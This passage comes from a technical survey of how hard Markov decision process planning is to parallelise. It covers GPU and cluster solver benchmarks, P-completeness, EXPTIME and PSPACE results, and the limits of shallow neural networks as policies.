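| 41 | 22 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,001 | 22 | 98 | 2.9 | 33 |
| 2,001 | 203 | 1,996 | 19 | 104 |
| 10,001 | 203 | 9,973 | 87 | 115 |

Both terms of Brent's bound are visible in these times. Between 41 and 1,001 states, the GPU's time hardly changes because idle cores take up the extra work. Most of the time goes to calculating the 8,784 hours one after another, at about 0.3 milliseconds each, and much of that 0.3 milliseconds is probably the overhead of starting each calculation. From 2,001 to 10,001 states, the GPU's time rises almost in proportion to the work, so its cores are already busy and only more cores would reduce the time.

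Small problems may gain nothing from a GPU. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) tests value iteration on MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. The GPU version is faster only above roughly 25,000 transitions. On the largest of 35 models, it takes 30 seconds, compared with 372 for the same package on a CPU and 1,235 and 6,865 for two older programs. The GPU version is therefore 12 times as fast as the CPU version and 41 and 228 times as fast as the older programs, but the last two speedups also include differences in software.

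Markov's *Know Your Limits*, a 2013 review of Greenlaw and colleagues' textbook, gives a simple way to check such speedup figures. A program running on k processors cannot consistently be more than k times as fast as the best program for one of them. Larger total cache memory can add only a constant factor.

This check is useful for *From Sequential to Parallel* (2026), which runs dynamic programming for delivery planning over many random scenarios at once. On one task with a million scenarios, the GPU is about 80 times faster than a single CPU thread and 20 times faster than eight threads. On another task with 200,000 scenarios, the GPU is reported to be about 93,000 times faster than one thread. The GPU has only a few thousand cores, so parallelism alone cannot explain that speedup, and the CPU program was probably far from the best possible. The scenarios are also independent, which makes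 them much easier to divide among processors than the steps of a single plan.

Large MDPs may not fit in one computer's memory. *madupite* (Gargiani, Pawlowsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a solver, intended for MDPs with more than a million states, that divides both the table and the calculation among the machines of a cluster. Using 32 cores, it planned disease-control measures for a population of up to a million in less than ten seconds. The pendulum problem, with millions of states and a discount factor of 0.999, took less than an hour.

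To measure how well madupite uses additional processors, Gargiani and colleagues applied Amdahl's law. Suppose that a program can spread a share p of its single-processor running time evenly over R processors, and that the rest must run serially. The speedup is then

S(R) = 1 / (1 − p + p/R),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). They generated a random MDP with 100,000 states, 100 actions and 1.5 billion non-zero transition probabilities, and ran it on 1 to 48 processes. The best fit was p = 0.95, which gives a speedup of about 14 with 48 processes and a ceiling of 20.

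P-completeness does not explain this limit. Under Brent's bound, a single round of value iteration on that MDP could run more than 90 million times faster than on one processor. Gargiani and colleagues attribute the remaining 5% mainly to synchronisation and communication, which work and depth do not include.

Brent's bound gives nearly the same formula as Amdahl's law, with D/W as the serial share. For the two planning problems in the earlier table, the shares are about 9 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁵. The share shrinks as the number of states grows, so a speedup ceiling measured on one MDP does not apply to larger or smaller ones. Gargiani and colleagues found that going from one to six processes on a laptop brought little benefit on small MDPs and sometimes slowed the solver.

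GPUs also have difficulty with planners that search only the most promising futures. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars with incomplete information, explains that a GPU's cores work in groups that execute the same instruction. If the search requires different instructions within a group, the group runs them one after another while some of its cores wait. Splitting the work between a CPU and a GPU avoids some of this waiting but adds time for moving data between them.

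### Could a better method need fewer rounds?

P-completeness does not settle whether a method could reduce N rounds to √N, because √N rounds would still be too slow for NC. Anne Condon's theory of strict P-completeness addresses this question. By Greenlaw and colleagues' definition, a problem has polynomial speedup if a parallel algorithm beats its sequential time by a factor of at least n^ε, for some fixed ε above 0. A strictly P-complete problem has a known parallel algorithm that nobody can improve by another such factor unless every problem in P has polynomial speedup.

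The basic example is the square circuit, which has as many levels as gates in each level. Evaluating a square circuit of n gates level by level takes about √n steps in parallel. Condon showed that a square circuit with about t levels can simulate any program that runs for t steps on an ordinary sequential computer. This circuit has about t² gates, so the level-by-level method takes about t steps, about as many as the original program. Any method faster by a factor of n^ε would therefore speed up every such program.

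Condon also proved strict P-completeness for finite-horizon MDP planning when the horizon is proportional to the number of states. If the table has a separate part for each step, N states, N steps and a fixed number of actions give on the order of N³ entries, so the theorem's n^(1/3) is N. Value iteration takes the same number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing the time from N to N^0.9 would give every problem in P a polynomial speedup.

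This result is stronger evidence about value iteration than P-completeness provides, but it requires a stronger assumption, since NC could differ from P even if every problem in P had some polynomial speedup. The theorem applies to exact planning with a particular relation between horizon and number of states, and it does not rule out speedups by constant or logarithmic factors. It also does not limit the parallelism within each round, which can still reduce about N³ operations to roughly N steps.

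### The evidence that NC differs from P

All these conclusions depend on NC being smaller than P, which researchers believe largely because attempts to prove the opposite have failed. An NC algorithm for the circuit value problem would automatically speed up every polynomial-time program. The best general methods that Greenlaw and colleagues describe fall far short of that. One of them simulates T steps of a Turing machine in about √T parallel steps. It builds a table of what the machine does in √T steps from every possible situation, then looks up √T entries in sequence. For a million steps, it needs about a thousand lookups but more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ processors. With polynomially many processors, the comparable methods achieve only a constant-factor speedup.

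Faster parallel simulations exist for Turing machines whose reading heads rarely reverse direction as they move along the tape. Nicholas Pippenger showed that polynomial-time Turing machines solve exactly the problems in NC if their heads reverse at most a power of log n times. Between reversals, such a machine is simple enough to simulate quickly in parallel. A general polynomial-time program may need polynomially many reversals, and nobody knows how to remove them.

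Some natural approaches to evaluating circuits quickly in parallel provably fail. Allan Borodin showed that any NC algorithm can run on one processor with memory bounded by a power of log n, so an NC algorithm for circuit evaluation would need very little memory. The obvious way to save memory is to discard gate values and recompute them when needed. Wolfgang Paul, Robert Tarjan and James Celoni found circuits with n gates for which every such method must hold on the order of n/log n values at once. For a million gates, n/log n is about 50,000, whereas (log n)² is about 400. Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no evaluation method that differed from these in any important way.

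In the 1990s, Ketan Mulmuley proved a lower bound for parallel machines without bit operations. As Grochow (2014) describes in *Approaches to the P versus NP Question*, these machines can add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of any length in one step and compare a number with zero, but they cannot read a number's binary digits. With polynomially many processors, they take more steps than any fixed power of log n to find the largest flow through a network, although the problem is in P.

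The model covers many real algorithms, including fast parallel methods for shortest paths and linear equations. Mulmuley's result therefore shows that the kinds of arithmetic and comparison they use are not enough to put everything in P into NC. Grochow notes that the bound also holds for randomised algorithms and for some approximate versions of the problem.

Without bit operations, these machines are slow even at finding out whether an n-bit number x is odd. Every test checks the sign of a polynomial in x, whose degree can at most double with each step. In a short time, the tests together can distinguish far fewer than 2ⁿ cases, so some neighbouring numbers x and x + 1 give the same result on every test. The machine then gives the same answer for both, although only one is odd.

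Mulmuley's bound still holds if the machine can also halve numbers and test whether they are odd. Grochow explains that a machine that could also read the middle digits would be equivalent to the ordinary model, so proving the bound for that machine would separate NC from P. Nobody had done this when he wrote.

The bound also does not apply to the MDPs that evaluate circuits. Their inputs consist of wiring and true-or-false values, which a machine can store as zeros and ones. On these numbers, multiplication computes AND and subtraction from 1 computes NOT, so the machine can run any Boolean circuit even without bit operations.

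Markov's review described NC versus P as unresolved in 2013. Exact planning has an NC algorithm if and only if the two classes are equal, so a proof that they differ would rule one out. Even if they are equal, the algorithm might need too many processors, or time that grows as too large a power of log n, to be useful.

### Criticisms of NC

NC ignores communication delays. Markov cites a 1998 paper by David Fisher that accounts for them. In t units of time, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. In d dimensions, that is on the order of tᵈ processors, each performing at most about t operations, so the total work is at most on the order of tᵈ⁺¹. On a flat chip, a calculation with 10¹¹ operations therefore takes at least about 4,600 units of time, ignoring constant factors. Because this bound rules out an exponential speedup in any fixed number of dimensions,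 Markov questions whether NC is relevant to the physical world.

Communication can add much more time than this minimum suggests. A million processors on a flat chip form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and a message between opposite corners crosses about 2,000 links. If an action can lead to any state, one round of value iteration may take thousands of units of time instead of nine. Messages can stay short if actions lead only to neighbouring states, as in a maze.

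These delays weaken positive results such as the NC algorithms for deterministic MDPs, but not the evidence that planning is hard to parallelise.

Greenlaw and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that a polynomial number of processors may not be feasible, since hardware seems to be a different kind of resource from time. For a million states, Csanky's formula requires about 5 × 10²³ processors to evaluate one policy. By contrast, Gargiani and colleagues solved a deterministic maze of about a million states in under 1.6 minutes on 32 cores. Planning in the maze is in NC, but one round of path doubling would take about 10¹⁸ additions, while one round of value iteration checks five million transitions.

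Membership in NC depends on how running time grows, so it can also be a poor guide to speed at ordinary sizes. A method that takes √n steps does not meet NC's time limit, but when n is a million it is about eight times faster than one that takes (log₂ n)³ steps, which does. Membership also depends on the worst case. A single family of difficult MDPs is enough to make planning P-complete, even if policy iteration needs fewer than 20 rounds to solve most of the MDPs that people build.

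## Long horizons and compactly described worlds

The P-completeness theorem concerns running time relative to the length of the input, where the input lists every state and the horizon is no longer than that list. Much shorter inputs can describe equally large problems. A horizon of a trillion steps takes 40 binary digits to write down, and 40 yes-or-no variables can distinguish about a trillion states. Both kinds of shorthand make planning much harder relative to the length of the input.

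Unfolding a Markov decision process in time gives a separate copy of every state for each step. The width of the unfolded process is the number of states, and its depth is the horizon. Both are polynomial in the input length when the process is given as an explicit table and the horizon is short. Writing the horizon in binary can make the depth exponential, and a compact description can make the width exponential.

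### A horizon written in binary

Suppose the table is explicit, the rules are the same at every step, and the input gives the horizon H in binary. Value iteration still finds the optimum, but it needs H rounds, which can be exponential in the number of digits of H. The 1987 paper left a wide gap between the upper bound, exponential time, and the only known lower bound, which was that the problem is at least as hard as everything in P.

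In many MDPs the best action stops changing once the end is far enough away. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, used this fact to skip most of the rounds under the discounted objective:

1. Run value iteration backwards from the end until the actions it selects also form an optimal policy for the process that runs forever.
2. Keep that policy for all the earlier steps, and compute its cost by repeated squaring.

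Value iteration selects only optimal actions after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the table and in 1/(1 − γ), because by then its error is too small to make it choose a suboptimal one. Repeated squaring takes on the order of n³ log H arithmetic operations for n states.

For the workshop with γ = 0.9, Tseng's formula guarantees the right policy after 188 rounds. The policy settles much sooner, because "run when good, service when worn" is optimal on every day but the last. Over a trillion days, the planner needs about 40 squarings and at most as many further products to combine the results.

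This method is exact if the endless process has only one optimal policy that doesn't depend on the time step. Otherwise the best action may keep changing with the number of steps left. Tseng's example has two states, A and B, and the only cost comes at the end. In each state, the planner can either switch to the other state or toss a coin to decide where to go. Suppose ending in A costs 1 and ending in B costs nothing. With one step to go, the planner should switch from A and toss the coin in B. With two steps to go, it should toss the coin in A and switch from B, and the pattern keeps alternating.

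A planner that tolerates a small error can ignore such changes when γ is well below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all the rewards after the first 66 steps are together worth less than 0.01, so 66 rounds give an error of at most 0.01 for every horizon from 66 steps to a trillion.

### Why the exact problem takes exponential time

Balaji and colleagues closed the gap by proving that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) call such problems "provably intractable" in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*. P-completeness, by contrast, is only conditional evidence that a problem is hard to parallelize.

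Value iteration stores only one number per state, but these numbers can become too long for polynomial memory. A value can halve at every step, so after a trillion steps it may need a trillion binary digits. For a fixed policy, a computer can get around this by representing each long number by its remainders after division by many small primes, then adding and multiplying the remainders separately. Choosing the better of two actions, however, requires comparing two numbers, and Balaji and colleagues know of no efficient way to do that directly from the remainders.

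The lower bound was also difficult to prove. Problems on graphs and circuits often become exponentially harder when a short description replaces the full list of parts. The standard proof simulates a Turing machine that runs for exponential time, using a structure in which each layer is large enough to hold the machine's whole tape. The tape can be exponentially long, but an MDP with an explicit table has only polynomially many states in each layer, too few to hold such a tape.

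Balaji and colleagues instead store the tape in the digits of the values. They translate the Turing machine into a counter program, then into a repeated list of arithmetic commands, and finally into an MDP.

A counter program can add, subtract and compare whole numbers and jump from one instruction to another. One number holds the tape up to the machine's reading head, and another holds the rest. Each symbol takes three binary digits, such as 110 for a and 101 for b, with the symbol nearest the head in front. For example, if the number is 101 110 (46 in decimal), adding 6 · 64 = 384 puts an a in front, giving 110 101 110. Subtracting 384 and multiplying by 8 removes the a and moves the b to the front, giving 101 110 000. Multiplying by 8 takes three doublings, and the program never has to divide.

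The next translation removes the jumps. It produces a fixed list of additions, subtractions and maximums, which the computer carries out in full again and again. To record that instruction q is due, the list keeps the product Q = qx alongside each number x. For any instruction p, the expression

max(0, x + min(Q − px, px − Q))

equals x if p = q and 0 otherwise. If x = 5 and instruction 3 is due, then Q = 15. The expression gives max(0, 5 + 0) = 5 for p = 3, and max(0, 5 − 5) = 0 for p = 4. Adding it to another number therefore changes that number only when instruction p is due. A similar expression handles comparisons, as long as the two numbers being compared differ by enough. Balaji and colleagues arrange the counter program so that they always do.

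Value iteration has no subtraction, so the list can't use it either. Instead, each number is represented as a variable minus a common offset. Raising the offset and all but one of the variables by the same amount then lowers that one variable's number and leaves the rest unchanged.

The remaining list of sums and maximums translates directly into an MDP. Each variable becomes a state, a maximum becomes a choice of action, and a sum of two variables becomes a move to one of two states with probability 1/2 each. Suppose each repetition replaces x with the larger of x + y and y + y, and at the same time replaces y with x + x. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, three repetitions give (x, y) = (2, 0), (2, 4) and (8, 4).

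In the corresponding MDP, state x has one action that leads to x or y with equal probability and another that leads to y. State y always leads to x. The highest probability of being in y after exactly three steps is 8/8 = 1 from x and 4/8 = 1/2 from y. The denominator is 2³ = 8 because each of the three steps uses an average, which is half of a sum.

To turn these probabilities into rewards, Balaji and colleagues split each step into two halves. The target state, y in this example, gives its reward in the first half, and every other state gives an equivalent reward in the second. Every complete step therefore adds the same reward. If the horizon ends halfway through a step, the total depends only on the probability of being in the target state at that moment.

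The construction works for every discount factor. It does not contradict Tseng's result, because all policies would earn the same total if the process ran forever, so the infinite-horizon optimal policy is not unique. Near-optimal planning remains easy when γ is well below 1, because the policy affects only the last reward, which discounting makes negligible over a long horizon. Finding the exactly optimal first action can still take exponential time.

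Long numbers are essential to this proof, whereas the reduction from circuits depended only on whether the planner could avoid certain states with probability 1. Balaji and colleagues note that the corresponding question for an explicit table, whether a planner can reach a target with certainty within H steps, is still in P when H is written in binary. Each extra step can only add to the set of states from which the planner can do so, and with N states the set stops growing after at most N steps.

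Balaji and colleagues leave open the complexity of the threshold question of whether some policy achieves a given expected reward. Their proof compares the values of two actions, and those values may differ only in digits far beyond the last digit of any threshold short enough to write in the input.

### States described by variables

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) explains why researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe states by their features. In its example, an office robot delivers mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Each state combines one of five locations, one of five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee, which gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. With seven actions, an explicit table would contain 1.12 million transition probabilities, and each further yes-or-no feature would quadruple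 that number. A neural network that acts in such a world also receives the features as input, rather than a table of states.

A compact description gives rules for how each variable changes. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a small decision tree for each pair of action and variable. In their sand castle example, trying to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. When the attempt fails, an existing moat collapses with probability 1/2. The trees can refer to both the old and the new values of variables, so they can make the moat's collapse depend on whether the attempt failed.

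Suppose the workshop has 40 machines and the owner can service at most one each day. One yes-or-no variable per machine records whether it is good or worn. The owner has 41 actions, one for servicing each machine and one for servicing none. The compact description needs 41 × 40 = 1,640 small decision trees, plus the costs. There are 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion, so an explicit table would hold about 5 × 10²⁵ probabilities. Storing just one eight-byte value for each state would take almost nine terabytes.

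Planning can be easy even when there are many states. If the owner could service any number of machines each day, planning would be easy because each machine would be a separate two-state problem. Because the owner can service only one a day, the decision about each machine depends on the condition of the others. The complexity results describe the worst case over all the ways variables can affect one another.

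In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability in a compactly described world. Exponential time is enough because a computer can write out the explicit table and solve the resulting MDP.

The lower bound follows from the standard argument for short descriptions, which applies because the unfolded process can be exponentially wide. Forty binary variables are enough to number the gates in a circuit with a trillion gates, and short rules can describe the wiring if it follows a regular pattern. The planner again chooses at the OR gates and chance chooses at the AND gates, so planning can evaluate circuits exponentially larger than the description of the process.

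Planning becomes somewhat easier when the plan may take only polynomially many steps. Littman showed that it is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. One processor can explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and a running result for each step. For 1,000 steps and 40 variables, the states on a branch take 40,000 bits. The search is slow, though, because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps.

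A logical game shows why this case is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The planner and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, with chance tossing a coin each time. To make the formula true with certainty, the planner needs a strategy that works for every possible sequence of tosses. The game has a short description, but the number of possible plays grows exponentially with the number of variables. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

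*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that hiding the state from the planner makes planning PSPACE-complete, even with an explicit table and a short horizon. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) reports no known result that settles the problem's complexity when the horizon is written in binary.

These results do not carry over directly to discounted planning with a moderate discount factor γ. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk point out that turning a compactly described goal problem into a discounted one may require a γ exponentially close to 1. If γ is fixed, a near-optimal planner needs to look only a limited number of steps ahead, so polynomial memory is enough.

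A good policy may also be too long to write down. In *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, Liberatore (2004) showed that some compactly described MDPs have policies with no polynomial-size description, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

### Parallel time and sequential memory

The parallel computation thesis, which Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer proposed in 1976, connects these classes with parallel hardware. It holds that the time a problem needs on any reasonable parallel machine is polynomially related to the memory it needs on a sequential one. The thesis is informal because it does not define "reasonable", but Fortune and Wyllie proved a version of it for parallel machines with shared memory in *Parallelism in Random Access Machines*.

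In this model, each running processor can start another in one step, so there may be 2ᵀ processors after T steps. The number of configurations of a sequential computation that uses S bits of memory is at most exponential in S. With one processor for each configuration, the doubling method used to run log-space reductions in NC finds the outcome in time proportional to S.

A sequential machine can also simulate T parallel steps with on the order of T² bits of memory, which is too little to store the contents of exponentially many processors. To find what one processor did at a given step, the machine computes the earlier steps on which that result depends. It saves memory by recomputing them whenever it needs them again, which repeats a great deal of work. At most T calculations are unfinished at any time, and each takes on the order of T bits.

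PSPACE is therefore exactly the class of problems that this parallel machine can solve in polynomial time with up to exponentially many processors. Value iteration stays within these time and processor limits for compactly described planning over polynomially many steps. In the workshop with 40 machines, one round takes 48 parallel steps: one for the multiplications, 40 to add up 2⁴⁰ products, one to add the immediate cost and six to find the smallest of 41 results. Planning 1,000 days would take 48,000 parallel steps but would need about 5 × 10²⁵ processors.

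Polynomially many processors cannot solve this problem in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, because one processor could simulate them all in polynomial time. Using exponentially many processors is unrealistic, because the number that a signal can reach grows only polynomially with time.

EXPTIME-complete planning is harder still. If exponentially many processors could solve it in polynomial time, Fortune and Wyllie's simulation would solve it with polynomial memory, and PSPACE would equal EXPTIME. Researchers generally believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Even without that assumption, polynomially many processors cannot solve the problem in polynomial time, because the total work provably grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case.

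PSPACE relates to EXPTIME as NC relates to P, but at an exponentially larger scale. If NC equalled P, a parallel machine could write out the explicit table of a compactly described MDP and run an NC planning algorithm on it. The logarithm of the table's length is polynomial in the length of the description, so this would take polynomial time on exponentially many processors. PSPACE would then equal EXPTIME. A proof that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME would therefore prove that NC differs from P.

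Some speedup is possible even for the hardest of these problems. Williams, in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, showed that a number of processors polynomial in t can reduce any sequential computation of t steps to on the order of t/log t steps. This improves on the constant-factor speedups that Greenlaw and colleagues described. The speedup is on the order of log t, and log₂ t is about 40 for a computation of a trillion steps. If t is exponential in the input length, the method needs exponentially many processors and still takes exponential time.

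Parallel hardware is much better at testing a plan than at finding the best one. A processor can simulate a compactly described world by drawing new values for the variables one at a time, without listing the states. About 18,000 independent simulations, which can all run at once, are enough to estimate a plan's probability of success to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states there are. Computing the probability precisely enough to compare it with an arbitrary threshold is much harder.

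The table below covers exact planning when the planner observes the state and chooses among actions with random outcomes. Where the horizon is written in binary, the complexity class listed is for finding the optimal first action.

| Description | Horizon | Complexity | What parallel hardware can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit table | At most polynomial in the table's size | P-complete | Share the work within each round, but not reach a power of log n with polynomially many processors unless NC = P |
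| Explicit table | Written in binary | EXPTIME-complete | Share the work within each round, but not reach polynomial time even with exponentially many processors unless PSPACE = EXPTIME |
| Compact | Polynomial in the description's length | PSPACE-complete | Reach polynomial time with exponentially many processors, but not with polynomially many unless P = PSPACE |
| Compact | Unrestricted | EXPTIME-complete | Divide the states among exponentially many processors, but not reach polynomial time unless PSPACE = EXPTIME |

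## What a shallow network can compute about the best action

Finding a good policy and running it are separate computations, and the results so far concern finding one. With an explicit table, running the policy takes only a lookup. Once a planner has found the best action for each of 1,000 states, it can store the actions in a list, and the agent reads the entry for its current state. The agent doesn't have to repeat the planning, which may have taken thousands of sequential steps.

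With a compact description, as in the workshop with 40 machines, the list can be too long to store, so the agent has to compute its action from the 40 variables every time it acts. In much of modern reinforcement learning, a neural network with a fixed number of layers does this computation.

### Layers as parallel steps

The simplest kind of network, a multilayer perceptron, passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit applies a simple function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. All the units in a layer compute at the same time, so adding units to a layer increases the total work but not the depth, which grows with the number of layers.

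Complexity theorists compare these networks with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with polynomially many gates and a fixed number of levels can solve it at every input length n. The gates may have any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which is true when more than half of its inputs are true. The class AC⁰ is defined the same way but without MAJORITY gates. A perceptron with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units computes only functions in TC⁰ if its numbers have O(log n) bits.

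Replacing each large gate with a small network of two-input gates gives circuits of depth proportional to log n. TC⁰ is therefore part of NC, and probably a small part. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is still open whether TC⁰ equals P, although researchers believe P is much larger.

### A circuit inside the state

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a decision process whose state contains a Boolean circuit. The state also has a list with one entry for each of the circuit's n gates and inputs, and each entry is true, false or unknown. At first every entry is unknown. An action picks one gate or input. If the values that feed it are known, the process fills in its value, and otherwise the entry stays unknown. After n actions, the planner earns a reward of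 1 if the output gate's entry is true. (The published definition pays the reward at every step at which the entry is true. A planner would then gain by skipping gates that don't affect the output, which complicates the optimal policy.)

For the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, the planner can fill in the three inputs, then the OR gate, then the AND gate. These five actions earn 1 if all three inputs are true and 0 if x₃ is false, in which case no other actions would earn more.

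The rules of this process are in AC⁰, because updating an entry only requires looking up two values and applying one logical operation. The optimal policy is also in AC⁰. It picks the first unknown entry whose inputs are known, which fills in the whole list in n steps for any circuit. But the optimal value at the start is 1 if the circuit evaluates to true and 0 if it evaluates to false, so computing it is P-complete. Even an estimate with an error just below 1/2 would determine the circuit's output.

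Choosing an action is easy here because the environment evaluates the gates in sequence, one per step, and the planner only has to keep the process going. To predict the reward in advance, the planner would have to evaluate the gates itself.

A network of constant depth can therefore represent the rules and the optimal policy for circuits of every size, but it cannot represent the optimal value unless TC⁰ equals P. Feng and Zhong conclude that value-based learning methods may need more complex networks than methods that learn a policy directly. However, a value-based method can act well if its numbers rank the actions correctly, even if they are not the optimal values. In this process, the number of known entries is enough to rank the actions, because choosing an action that raises this number gives the optimal policy, and counting is in TC⁰.

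In other processes the policy is as hard to compute as the value. Another construction by Feng and Zhong puts a logical formula in the state. The planner first chooses whether to give up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or continue. If it continues, it sets the formula's variables one at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the formula comes out true. It should continue only if the formula can be made true, so choosing the first action is NP-complete.

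If the circuit process offered the same exit, choosing the best first action would be P-complete, because the planner should take the 0.5 if the circuit evaluates to false and decline it if the circuit evaluates to true. Always taking the exit would require no computation and still earn at least half the optimal reward.

### A forced choice between two circuits

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) constructed an environment in which no fast parallel rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal reward. This is the main result about decisions that they prove in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems, including decision making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

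In a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates, the depth of a gate is the length of the longest path to it from an input. Let d be the depth of the deepest gate that outputs true. In the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, d is 2 if all the inputs are true. If only x₃ is false, the AND gate outputs false but the OR gate still outputs true, so d is 1.

Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating d to within a fixed factor is P-complete. Liu and colleagues turned this into a decision problem:

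1. The planner sees a circuit with its input values, and next to it a chain of k alternating gates. The chain's input is true, so every gate in it outputs true.
2. The planner picks one gate, either from the circuit or from the chain. The environment removes the one it did not pick from.
3. In each later step, the planner may pick one more gate from what is left.
4. At the end, the reward is the depth of the deepest gate picked, provided that all the picked gates output true. If any of them outputs false, the reward is 0.

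The chain has value k and the circuit has value d, so the best possible reward is the larger of the two. The value k is known, but the planner has to determine whether d is larger.

If an NC algorithm for choosing actions always earned at least half of the best possible reward, it could be used to estimate d. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, a parallel machine sets up eleven copies of the environment, with chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 gates, and runs the algorithm on all of them at once. The algorithm might pick the circuit over the chain of 64 gates, but pick the chain of 128 gates over the circuit.

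- By picking the circuit, it can earn at most d. The other choice was worth 64, so its guarantee implies that d is at least 32.
- By picking the chain of 128, it can earn at most 128. The guarantee implies that the best possible reward is at most 256, so d is at most 256.

The same reasoning works for every circuit and every guaranteed fraction. If the guaranteed fraction is ε and the switch occurs between chains of k and 2k gates, then d lies between εk and 2k/ε. These bounds would give an NC method for estimating d to within a fixed factor, which Kirousis and Spirakis's theorem rules out unless NC equals P.

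If NC and P differ, then for any fixed fraction, every NC decision rule therefore earns less than that fraction of the optimum in some instance of this environment. The same is true of a rule that computes a value for each possible next state and moves to the one with the highest value. Liu and colleagues also prove that no NC algorithm can estimate the optimal values of all states to within fixed factors.

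The theorem depends less on long sequences of decisions than its setting suggests. The argument works just as well if the episode ends after one choice, because the difficulty lies in computing a gate's output.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain an experiment by Kevin Wang and colleagues on simulated robots. On a humanoid task, networks with eight layers of 256 units did better than networks with four layers of 4,096. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to trained networks. A humanoid's state also contains no arbitrary circuit, and deeper networks can do better for other reasons, such as being easier to fit to the task.

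### Why deterministic tables remain easy

The forced choice and the circuit-filling process are both deterministic, and deterministic planning is in NC when the input is an explicit table. This is compatible with the results for these two environments because they are given as compact descriptions, not as tables.

In the circuit-filling process, a circuit with n gates and inputs allows up to 3ⁿ lists of true, false and unknown entries. Path doubling would need a cost for every pair of these lists. In the forced choice, the state includes the set of gates picked so far, and n gates have 2ⁿ subsets.

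Limiting the planner to a single pick makes the table short, with one reward for each gate, equal to the gate's depth if it outputs true and 0 otherwise. Given this table, a parallel machine could find the best pick in about log n steps, since it only has to find the largest entry. But filling in the entries requires evaluating the circuit, whereas the 1987 reduction only had to copy the circuit's wiring.

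### Whether estimating returns takes serial time

The forced-choice theorem is about running a policy. Liu and colleagues also argue, less formally, that finding a policy is serial. Their example is policy gradient methods, which improve a network through many small changes, each based on estimates of the return, the total reward that the current policy collects. To guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, these estimates must be correct on average. They argue that such an estimate requires knowing the state at step i, which generally takes about i steps to reach.

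This is not true of explicit tables, for which evaluating a fixed policy is in NC.

A parallel machine can draw one random history without following it step by step. With 1,000 states and 1,024 steps, it first draws the next state under the policy for every state at every step. This gives 1,024 lists of 1,000 entries, and combining neighbouring lists in pairs yields the final state and total reward after ten rounds. The method makes about a million draws instead of 1,024, but needs far fewer sequential steps.

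Discounting weakens the argument further. A simulation can stop after each step with probability 1 − γ and add up the rewards without discounting them. Its average total equals the expected discounted return, because it is still running at step t with probability γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, it lasts ten steps on average, regardless of the number of states.

The argument is much stronger for compactly described worlds with long horizons. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a list of eight cases determines each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting one cell after n steps is P-complete, even though the process involves no chance or choice. A row of m cells has 2ᵐ configurations, too many for the method of combining lists. Simulating this world is hard to parallelise, so estimating the return is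 too if a reward depends on such a cell.

Even then, many simulations can run in parallel, which makes the average estimate more precise but doesn't shorten any single simulation. A learner can also use estimates that are wrong on average, in which case it is no longer guaranteed to reach the optimal policy but may still find a good one.

### Ways round the decision theorem

Liu and colleagues list four ways in which the theorem could fail to matter:

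- NC might equal P, which they consider unlikely.
- A learning algorithm could spend a polynomial number of serial steps on finding the right policy, then compress it into one that runs quickly.
- The policy itself could be serial, like methods that simulate the environment before each decision.
- Very poor results may be tolerable if they are rare.

The second matters most for trained networks. The theorem covers only decision rules whose circuits a machine with logarithmic memory can write down for each input size. Training a network can involve millions of updates in sequence, and the weights store their result. When the trained network chooses an action in a few layers, it draws on that computation.

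How much stored computation helps depends on what changes from one decision to the next. If the environment always presents the same circuit with the same inputs, training can find the best gate once and store it. If the environment may present any circuit of a given size, a network of polynomial size must handle exponentially many circuits. A network that always earned a fixed fraction of the optimum would then give every problem in P a family of small, shallow circuits. Nobody has ruled out such circuits, including ones that are very hard to find, but most researchers expect that they don't exist.

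Most useful environments lie between these extremes. In the workshop with 40 machines, the wear probabilities and costs stay the same and only the machines' condition changes. Serial planning might find a simple rule that a shallow network could apply, such as a priority order for servicing worn machines. No general theorem guarantees that a good simple rule exists.

### One pass through a transformer

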